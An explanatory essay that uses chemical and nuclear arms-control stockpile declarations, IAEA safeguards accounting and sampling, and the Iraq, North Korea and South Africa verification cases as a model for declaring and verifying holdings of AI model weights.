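# Stockpile declarations in chemical and nuclear arms control as a model for declaring AI model holdings

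## What an inventory declaration is, and what model weights are

An inventory declaration is a formal statement by a state or company of what controlled items it holds, how much, and where. Chemical and nuclear arms control both start from such statements. A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must list its chemical weapons, and a government without nuclear weapons that joins the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must list its nuclear material. International inspectors then compare the list with what they find.

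Researchers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build and that people could lose control of it. They add that rival states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust the others to do the same. If governments did agree to limit who may hold the most capable AI models, could they begin with a list of holdings, as the chemical and nuclear agreements do?

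A declaration regime has four steps. The holder declares what it has. Inspectors check the list by counting, weighing and sampling the items on it. The holder then destroys its stock, or keeps it within an agreed limit, while inspectors watch. Inspectors also look for anything the holder left off the list. In practice the steps overlap, and the search for missing items can go on for years after the first list arrives. The declaration provides the starting figure, without which a promise to destroy or limit a stock means little.

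### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors check a declaration for correctness, meaning that the items on it are as described, and for completeness, meaning that nothing that should be on it is missing.

Suppose a divorce court tells each spouse to list every bank account, and one spouse lists two, holding £4,000 and £11,000. The other spouse's lawyer can check the list's correctness in an afternoon by asking both banks for statements, and a matching statement settles the question for that account. But the statements may show no trace of a third account at a bank abroad. To test the list's completeness, the lawyer has to look at other evidence, such as old tax returns, transfers to unfamiliar destinations, and spending that the known income does not explain. However long that search lasts, finding no hidden account still leaves some doubt about whether one exists.

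In the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2003, Richard Hooper, who managed a reform of nuclear inspections in the 1990s, described how inspectors check a state's declaration. They can establish that it is correct one site at a time, by closing each site's accounts every year and verifying what moves in and out. To judge whether it is complete, they have to consider the country as a whole. They check whether its imports, its production of nuclear material and the equipment it buys fit the programme it has described, and whether dust and soil samples show traces of undeclared work. Hooper thought inspectors could not answer these questions well without a high level of cooperation from the state, which is a problem because a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

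Baker and colleagues apply both words to AI, writing that verifiers would check that declarations are "correct and complete". They also point out that an accurate list can record a breach of the rules. For example, a company might openly declare a model that lacks a required approval and hope that nobody notices. Somebody therefore has to compare the list's contents with the rules as well as check it for lies.

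### Two treaties that begin with a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright, so a state that declares a stockpile must then destroy it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies this. Any chemical intended for use in weapons counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the convention names it, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. But in May 2026 the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

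The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the measures by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Members do not have to destroy their uranium or plutonium and may keep it for peaceful use while the agency audits the accounts. The duty to accept safeguards covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including any that the government failed to declare. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) therefore gives inspectors three aims: to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. According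 to the glossary, safeguards can provide "credible assurances" but not absolute ones.

The five nuclear-weapon states are largely outside this arrangement. They give the IAEA a list of eligible civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The NPT does not require them to declare their warheads, so the chemical treaty is the closer example of a declaration that covers actual weapons stockpiles.

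### Checking a civilian programme, or checking a rival

Nuclear verification serves two purposes, and in the essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that people writing about AI often confuse the two. The IAEA does what the essay calls "intra-state" verification, which establishes that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control relies on "inter-state" verification, in which states that have agreed limits on each other's weapons or tests check whether the others are complying.

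Arms control of this kind can be very intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this case and compares it with 98 other compliance mechanisms, from 33 treaties in all. In agreements between two states, the parties sent their own inspectors 95% of the time. In agreements among many states, an institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect, since mutual visits are harder to arrange among a hundred governments than between two.

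The CWC has a standing inspectorate, as the IAEA does, but its inspectors verify a weapons ban that states have imposed on one another. It therefore does not fit neatly on either side of the distinction Panda and McKeon drew for nuclear weapons.

For AI, the choice would determine who declares and what counts as a breach. If every government had to list the advanced models inside its borders so that an agency could confirm their civilian use, a breach would be secret military use or a refusal to admit inspectors. If the United States and China agreed to limit how many models above some capability level each could hold, exceeding that limit would be a breach, whatever the models were used for. An undeclared copy would defeat either agreement, though in the second case the injured party would be a rival with its own intelligence services and grounds for suspicion.

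### What model weights are

The declared item would be a file of numbers. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each number in the file, called a weight, records the strength of one connection. During training, a computer runs the network on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The finished weights contain almost everything the developer has paid for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

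Running a model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights onto chips and using them to compute an answer. This doesn't change the weights, so the owner can run the same file millions of times or run many copies at once. Most users never have the file and instead send questions to the company's computers and receive answers. A company can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", and it then cannot recall the copies. A model is also different from a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A government that asked a company to declare its products would therefore get a different list from one that asked for its models.

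Developers commonly make a new model from an old one in two ways. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, such as training a general model on X-ray images so that it reads scans better. It takes much less computing than the original training and produces a new set of weights that keeps most of the old set's abilities. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The developer does not need the teacher's weights to do this. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the reasoning of its R1 model to fine-tune other models in this way, including DeepSeek-V3. That fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting V3's original training.

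Fine-tuning and distillation both complicate a declaration. A company that declares one model in January might have forty fine-tuned versions of it by June, and the rules would have to specify whether these count as one entry or forty-one. Distillation can reproduce much of a declared model's ability in a file that shares none of its numbers, held by someone who never had access to the original.

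### How large the file is

The size of a model file is a matter of multiplication. Engineers call the adjustable numbers in a model its parameters, and for present purposes these are the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte.

A portable drive that fits in a coat pocket holds that much. Sending the file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours.

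In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), a software developer and AI blogger, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, because developers can round the numbers to store them more compactly. At 16 bits each, the same number of parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes, so file size alone is a poor way to describe a model in an inventory. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that anyone may download, modify and fine-tune the weights. Even Moonshot therefore could not list everyone who holds a copy.

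The chips that train and run such models are physical objects in large buildings. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, contrasts them with data and algorithms, "which are easily copied and shared". Weights are also easy to copy, and this accounts for much of the difficulty of declaring them.

### A working practice and a proposal

No treaty today requires a state or a company to declare the AI models it holds. The European Union ratified the first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, in May 2026. The convention sets out principles on transparency, accountability, oversight and non-discrimination (CADE, *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*), but it does not create an inventory of models. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related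 incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) mentions no exchange of model lists. Some governments require developers to report on their models under domestic law, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting is no substitute for outside verification.

The comparison is therefore between arms control declarations, which inspectors have checked for decades, and AI declarations, which exist only on paper. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that the AI verification methods under discussion vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

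Governments also have not settled what an AI declaration would list. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while a chemist can test for a substance. They add that the CWC's 1997 inspection procedures still largely hold, but AI capabilities change every six to twenty-four months. A threshold for "most capable" could be out of date before the first declarations were submitted.

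The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a modest proposal in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the owner of the computers would verify the notice before letting the work start. Baker and colleagues go much further, proposing that organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips confidentially declare the chips and what they do with them, including the model weights, training data and code. They define a declaration as complete if it omits no large cluster of chips and no large-scale use of one, so a complete declaration need not state how many copies of the weights exist.

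## Nuclear safeguards check the material a state declares (1968 to 1990)

When the NPT took effect in 1970, each member without nuclear weapons had to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but the treaty did not spell out the terms. The agency's Board of Governors set up a special committee to negotiate them, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*. The committee produced *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

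The document is a template. The IAEA's Board asked its Director General to use the text "as the basis for negotiating safeguards agreements", according to the agency's June 1972 reprint. The agreements that followed stay close to it. Iran's, published by the IAEA as *INFCIRC/214*, repeats the clause on random sampling almost word for word but changes "should" to "shall".

### The initial report

A state's declaration begins with an initial report on all nuclear material under safeguards. The state must send it within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the report must show what the state held on the last day of that month. If an agreement took effect on 9 March, the state would have until 30 April to report what it held on 31 March. The agency then draws up a single inventory for the whole country and updates it from later reports and its own findings.

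Even a complete declaration under INFCIRC/153 leaves out some of a country's uranium by design. The accounts start once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they don't include ore in a mine or a processing plant. A state can also have small holdings exempted, including up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, the amount the agency treats as enough raw material for one bomb. And a government may withdraw material for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as submarine reactor fuel, if it informs the agency and makes no weapons with the material.

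Inspectors check the initial report by visiting any place where the report, or an inspection made to check it, indicates that there is nuclear material. They must give at least a week's notice. This access lasts only until the agency and the state have agreed detailed arrangements for each facility. After that, routine inspectors may examine a plant's records but may go only to its "strategic points", the places where they can take the necessary measurements or keep watch.

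### How much material, and how quickly

The template defines the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that inspectors only have to show that a significant quantity of material cannot be accounted for, not that anybody is building a bomb.

The template does not define how much material is significant or how soon detection is timely. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how technical advisers worked on these questions for several years and gave the agency a set of numbers in 1977. The advisers offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

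A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that enrichment concentrates. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The agency also estimates a conversion time for each material, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn it into finished bomb components. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the IAEA's current glossary, and the detection goals come from an older edition that Cochran reproduces. "Irradiated" fuel has been inside a running reactor, which makes it dangerously radioactive and slow to process.

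| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

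Critics have criticized both sets of numbers. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the significant quantity for the least material a bomb needs, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Cochran would cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, and cites estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon takes between 3 and 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. Moore says the significant quantity has stayed the same because halving it would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money.

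The timing is open to a similar complaint. Cochran calculates that in July 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which fits the agency's estimate of 7 to 10 days. On these figures, a one-month detection goal is too long to catch a prepared state before it has its components. Cochran adds that even the shorter period would leave no time for the Board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) still found a wide range of views among specialists on what timeliness meant and how much of it safeguards needed.

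Inspectors also did not always reach the goals. According to FDD (2017), 276 facilities in 2000 held material that a state could use directly in a bomb or extract from spent fuel. The agency fully met its quantity goal in 88% of cases and its timeliness goal in 85%.

### Balancing the books

Safeguards accounting divides a country's nuclear plants into material balance areas. An area may be a whole reactor or part of a factory, if the staff can measure all the nuclear material that crosses its boundary and take stock of all the material inside. If one step of a process involves a commercial secret, the state may ask for a special area around that step. Inspectors can then account for the material that goes in and comes out without studying the step itself.

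The plant's operator records every change, and the government reports each month's changes to the agency within 30 days of the month's end. Adding them to the last stocktake gives the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The operator measures what is actually present, usually once a year. Inspectors compare the government's reports with the plant's own records, which the operator must keep for at least five years. They also make independent measurements. They watch the staff take samples, obtain duplicates for analysis, check that the scales are calibrated, and may bring their own instruments. They may not run the plant's equipment and must ask the operator to do it.

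The difference between the books and the stocktake is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose that a plutonium plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 120 kg, ships 115 kg and measures 503.5 kg at the end. Then

MUF = 500 + 120 − 115 − 503.5 = 1.5 kg.

The closing stock should have been 505 kg according to the books, but the plant found 1.5 kg less. The significance of this gap depends on how accurately the plant measures. Each of the four figures in the balance has some error, and statisticians combine these errors into one standard deviation for the material unaccounted for (MUF). If that standard deviation is 0.5 kg, the gap is three standard deviations from zero. If no material were missing and the errors were normally distributed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 370 balances.

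The agency usually sets its alarm threshold at two or three standard deviations. In this example, the gap of 1.5 kg is above the two-standard-deviation threshold of 1.0 kg and equal to the three-standard-deviation threshold. A lower threshold detects smaller losses but produces more false alarms. At two standard deviations, a plant with no missing material would trigger a false alarm about once in 22 balances.

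A real shortage is therefore likely, but it need not be theft. Plutonium may have built up unmeasured inside the equipment, or a clerk may have entered a shipment wrongly. The true loss is between 0.5 and 2.5 kg, with about 95% confidence, which is well short of 8 kg. But if the plant lost 1.5 kg in each of six successive periods, the total would reach 9 kg, so the agency also adds up the MUF over several periods. It is looking for what it calls protracted diversion, the removal of a significant quantity a little at a time.

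Accounting is much easier at a reactor, where the fuel comes in separate, numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, and the MUF should be zero. Some discrepancy is expected at plants that handle powders and liquids. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA's glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 1%, a figure from the 1970s that the agency still considers achievable.

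At a plant that handles a lot of plutonium, a 1% uncertainty in the accounts can amount to many kilograms. Cochran considers a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so 800 kg passes through, and an uncertainty of 1% comes to 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, so the same percentage comes to 80 kg, and removing 8 kg over the year would shift the balance by a tenth of a standard deviation. Cochran concludes that a state with such a plant could remove a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month without detection.

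Closing the balance more often helps because less plutonium passes through in each period, which makes the error in kilograms smaller. But if a scale always reads slightly high, the same error occurs in every balance, and averaging the results does not remove it.

### Checking a sample of containers

A cheat need not leave a gap in the books. The operator can take uranium out of a container, leave the declared weight unchanged and report a closing stock that agrees perfectly. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring the container. They cannot measure every container in a large store, so they choose some at random. The number they need is

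n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

Here N is the number of items in the store, and d is the number the operator would have to falsify to divert the goal quantity. The inspectors accept a chance β of missing every falsified item.

If inspectors check n of N items, they miss any particular item with probability 1 − n/N. They miss all d falsified items with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

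Take a store of 1,000 containers, each holding 2.5 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 25 kg, so a cheat who empties containers completely must empty ten of them, and d = 10. Let the inspectors accept a 5% chance of failure. Then

n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.741) ≈ 259.

Inspectors can leave about 740 containers unmeasured and still have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten empty ones, which is enough to expose the false declaration.

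The number of containers inspectors must check depends heavily on d. If the significant quantity were halved, the material from five containers would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to check 451 of the 1,000. If it were cut to an eighth, as Cochran wants, two containers would be enough, and inspectors would have to check 777. If a cheat needed only one item, as with copies of a model's weights, inspectors would have to check 950.

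Instead of emptying ten containers, the operator could get 25 kg by taking a tenth of the uranium from each of 100. By the same rule, inspectors would need only 30 checks to have a 95% chance of picking one of those containers, but each check would have to be accurate enough to detect that 10% was missing. If the operator took 1% from every container, inspectors could check any of them, but would need a measurement precise enough to detect a 1% shortage. Inspectors therefore test many items quickly with a radiation detector, which will reveal an empty container, and send samples from a few to a laboratory, which can detect a small shortage.

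### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

The template makes accounting the fundamental measure, with "containment and surveillance" as important support. These supporting measures include seals, cameras and other monitors, which inspectors use to maintain continuity of knowledge between visits, meaning an unbroken record of where a declared item has been. Without that record, a measurement from an earlier visit is of little use, because nobody knows what has happened to the container since.

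A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent them from opening it. The simplest kind closes a loop of wire around the lid and carries a unique number and markings, so that the operator cannot swap it for a new one. More elaborate seals send light through an optical fibre and record the time whenever the loop opens. Inspectors have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal, because someone could cut a hole in the container and leave the seal intact.

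Seals save inspectors much repeated work. Some power reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings. If the agency's seal on the reactor is intact, inspectors can complete the annual stocktake without verifying the fuel inside, which they examine when the operator next opens the core. During an inspection, an operator who is short of material might borrow some from another plant or present containers that inspectors have already counted. To guard against this, inspectors can also seal each item as they count it and use cameras to record any movement.

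A broken seal or a failed camera does not prove that anything is missing. Seals break by accident, and operators sometimes have to break them in an emergency. After either failure, the agency measures the material again. Where remeasuring would be difficult, it normally installs two systems from the start so that the record can survive a fault in one.

### Why the accounts can work

This method relies on some physical facts about uranium and plutonium, one of which is that matter is conserved. A plant that ships 5 kg of plutonium has 5 kg less afterwards, so receipts, shipments and stock must agree. Reactors create plutonium and use up uranium, and some forms of plutonium decay in storage, but these changes are predictable and the accounts have entries for them. Inspectors can check a reactor's entries against records of how much power it has produced.

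Because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, inspectors can also tolerate small errors, such as overlooking a few grams in a laboratory. They can leave most of a large store unchecked because a cheat would have to tamper with several containers to get enough for a bomb. If a single gram were enough, sampling would save almost no work, and an ordinary weighing error could hide enough material for an arsenal.

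Uranium and plutonium are also easy to recognise. Inspectors can weigh them and detect their radiation, and plutonium produces enough heat for a laboratory to calculate the quantity from the temperature. A dummy fuel assembly might weigh the right amount, but a radiation detector would show that it was not fuel. Inspectors can often do this test without opening the item, and they can repeat it with their own equipment if they distrust the operator's.

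Safeguards have continued to rely on accounting through later reforms. In a paper on how it plans inspections, the IAEA (2014) said that checking the accounts in the field would "remain at the core of safeguards implementation".

### Material that was never on the list

All these calculations start from figures the state supplies. Suppose a government leaves 30 kg of plutonium out of its initial report and keeps it in an undeclared building. The plutonium is missing from both the opening and closing stock, so the MUF stays at zero. It is also not among the 1,000 containers, so inspectors could measure every one of them and confirm that the declaration was correct without finding out that it was incomplete.

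The template also ties inspectors' time to what a state declares. For each reactor, it allows at most 50 inspector-days of routine work (a sixth of an inspector-year). For a large plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is at least 450 days. A facility with less than about 5 kg of plutonium, or the equivalent in uranium, gets no more than one routine inspection a year. Inspectors therefore spent most of their time in countries with large, open nuclear industries and little in countries that declared little. The detailed criteria that the agency began to write in 1988 also set the work by the type of facility and the material in it, without regard to other facts about the country.

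*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that the safeguards system was designed to focus on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In Baker's account, policy changed because the system missed Iraq's programme, which came close to producing a bomb.

The text of the agreements supports both the argument that they confined inspectors to declared material and the argument that the agency had not used all its powers.

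A government that wanted to limit inspectors to the material on its list could cite the rules on access. Routine inspections may go "only to the strategic points" and the records. Earlier inspections have broader access, but only to places where the initial report or inspections connected with it indicate that there is material. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must avoid undue interference in a state's nuclear activities. Its technical conclusion states the material unaccounted for (MUF) in each material balance area, and an undeclared store does not belong to any such area. These clauses do not seem to provide for searching a country for undeclared material.

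The case for a wider duty rests on the opening paragraphs. The state accepts safeguards on "all" nuclear material in "all" its peaceful nuclear activities, and the agency has a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to that material. Neither paragraph mentions declared material. A later clause allows the Board to act if the agency cannot verify that no material "required to be safeguarded" has been diverted, and that requirement does not depend on whether the state has reported the material. The IAEA takes this view in its glossary, although the glossary has no legal force.

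If a secret bomb programme fell outside the agreement because it is not a "peaceful" activity, as a defender of the narrower reading might argue, a state could escape safeguards by breaking its promise, which would be absurd. The clause on submarine fuel also makes that argument hard to sustain. It requires a government to tell the agency before moving material to a permitted military use, so a secret withdrawal for a forbidden use can hardly be exempt.

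The wider reading of what the agreement covers is much stronger, because otherwise a state could reduce the agency's duties by leaving things off its list. The difficulty was getting access. The template allows a "special inspection", which can go beyond the strategic points, when the agency considers its information inadequate. But the agency must consult the state first, and it obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board and then to three arbitrators. In an urgent case the Board can call on the state to act at once, but a state that still refuses can keep the inspectors out.

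The agency also needed a reason to request a special inspection. The clause on these inspections mentions information from the state, including its explanations, and from routine inspections, but not satellite photographs or intelligence from other governments. Because the agency sent its inspectors only to declared plants, it was unlikely to come across evidence of an undeclared one, and without such evidence it had little ground for demanding to look elsewhere.

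## Iraq, North Korea and South Africa raise the question of undeclared stocks (1991 to 2004)

Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA had to judge declarations from three governments that had done secret nuclear work. Iraq lied about it, North Korea refused access when the agency's measurements did not match the country's declaration, and South Africa opened its records.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers speculated about secret work elsewhere, but the agency had no hard information, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Thorne led one of the inspections that followed the 1991 Gulf War.

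After the war, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to declare all nuclear material usable in weapons and the related equipment and plants. It also authorised the IAEA to inspect known and suspected sites. On 18 April Iraq replied that it had no such material, although IAEA records showed highly enriched reactor fuel at Tuwaitha. Nine days later Iraq sent a longer list. According to an IAEA text from April 1992 reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the only nuclear material on this list was what Iraq had already declared under safeguards. Iraq also listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium ore plant, but it left out its enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat and its weapon development sites.

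The first inspectors arrived in May and soon located most of the safeguarded material. Iraq cooperated on this declared material. Its staff had moved the used reactor fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where it was. The rest of the site was harder to understand, because somebody had stripped the bombed buildings of equipment, wrecked some of them further and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover the traces. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for one.

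Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. American veterans of the wartime bomb project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya, and the evidence suggested calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate the two main forms of uranium. The discs were the magnets. Iraq had taken them to a military camp, where guards kept a second team out for three days. By then the camp was empty. The team arrived at another camp without warning. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred lorries carrying the equipment.

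On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods but still maintained that it had complied with the NPT. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. That is about forty times the amount the agency treats as enough raw material for one bomb. In September inspectors seized weapon design documents from a building in Baghdad and spent three days in its car park because Iraqi officials would not let them leave with the documents. Iraq acknowledged research on a weapon in October, six months after its first declaration.

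Routine accounting had played almost no part in this. The inspectors relied on foreign intelligence and on powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. Kelley (2023), who took part in the weapons inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, stresses in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that such a mandate is not a template for other cases.

### North Korea's samples and the inspection it refused

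North Korea's agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. In its initial report the following month, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990 from a few damaged fuel rods. It also said it had run its reactor only at low power and had not refuelled it. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) records that Western intelligence analysts doubted this history. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat output. Running at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would make 7.5 kg a year, nearly a significant quantity. The declared 90 grams was therefore plausible only if almost all the original fuel was still in the core.

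Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory where North Korea had chemically separated the plutonium. They could date the separation because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. About 4.7% of the plutonium-241 becomes americium in the first year and 13.5% within three years, so the proportion of americium shows when North Korea last purified the plutonium.

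The sample results suggested several operations between 1989 and 1991 instead of one. The plutonium and the waste also did not match, which suggested that North Korea had more of both somewhere. The agency could not tell from the samples whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms.

The United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two sites near the reactor that looked like disguised waste stores. Waste from these sites might have settled the question, because its quantity and composition would have shown how much fuel North Korea had processed. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea called them military sites and refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and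 in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants, but the special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The sampling worked well as a check on correctness. It gave inspectors physical grounds to reject a declaration within months of receiving it, whereas routine accounting in Iraq had not provided such grounds in two decades. To determine how much plutonium was missing, however, inspectors needed access that North Korea could withhold.

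Kelley counts only two special inspections, North Korea's and one in Romania in 1992, where a new government wanted to clear up its predecessor's secret work. Kelley argues that the IAEA has in practice forfeited the right to demand them by not using it. A formal demand challenges a state's sovereignty and can start a major crisis, so the agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which both sides can describe as voluntary. These visits leave inspectors dependent on the goodwill of the state they suspect.

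### South Africa opens its records

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and sent its initial report that autumn. It had to declare a large quantity of highly enriched uranium, made at a pilot plant that had run for years without full safeguards, but it did not yet say what the uranium had been for. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built nuclear weapons and taken them apart. Kelley counts seven devices, all dismantled in secret by 1991.

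The agency therefore had to check South Africa's past programme as well as its present stock. If the country had made more enriched uranium than it declared, the surplus might still be hidden. Inspectors went through the pilot plant's daily operating records and calculated how much enriched uranium the plant could have produced.

Their calculation depended on the uranium left over. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and divides it into an enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails. The uranium-235 that goes in must come out in one or the other, so

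product = tails × (0.711% − tails content) ÷ (product content − 0.711%).

For 1,000 kg of tails containing 0.2% uranium-235 and a product enriched to 93%, this gives

1,000 × 0.511 ÷ 92.289 ≈ 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

A plant's tails are a useful check because they are far bulkier than its product and much harder to lose. But small measurement errors matter a great deal. If inspectors misjudge the average uranium-235 content of 250 tonnes of tails by 0.01 percentage points, the error is 25 kg, which is one significant quantity.

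An early calculation seemed to leave some uranium-235 unexplained. After more work with the plant's staff, the IAEA reported in September 1993 that the amount the plant could have made was consistent with the initial report. This finding was persuasive, though it fell short of proving that nothing was missing, because the records, the measurements and the physical condition of the plant agreed, and because officials answered questions that went well beyond their legal duties.

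Inspectors had more difficulty with the weapons. South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons and the records about them before inviting anybody in, which made its honesty harder to demonstrate. The agency also had no expertise of its own in bomb design. A few specialists pieced the history together during cooperative visits. Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly.

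### Nuclear archaeology

One weakness of operating records is that the state being checked wrote them. Fetter points out that people who know a plant well could invent a self-consistent false history, and that a state could alter recent records without detection if it kept them on computers. (AI inspections that rely on records of chip use would face the same problem.) Fetter therefore looked for evidence in the plants themselves and called the method "nuclear archaeology".

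In a reactor, uranium atoms absorb neutrons and become plutonium. The permanent parts of the core absorb some neutrons too, and a few impurities in them turn into radioactive forms that last for tens of thousands of years. The state can remove the fuel and hide the plutonium, but these traces stay in the structure. The number of atoms changed is given approximately by

fraction converted = σ × Φ,

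where Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre and σ measures how readily the atom absorbs one. Take calcium, which is present in tiny amounts even in very pure graphite. For its main form σ is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ cm². If a laboratory finds that 0.41% of this calcium has become calcium-41, then

Φ = 0.0041 ÷ (0.41 × 10⁻²⁴) = 10²² neutrons per square centimetre,

which is what one would expect in a graphite reactor after decades of work. Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points, use a computer model of the core to estimate the total for the whole reactor, and convert that into plutonium.

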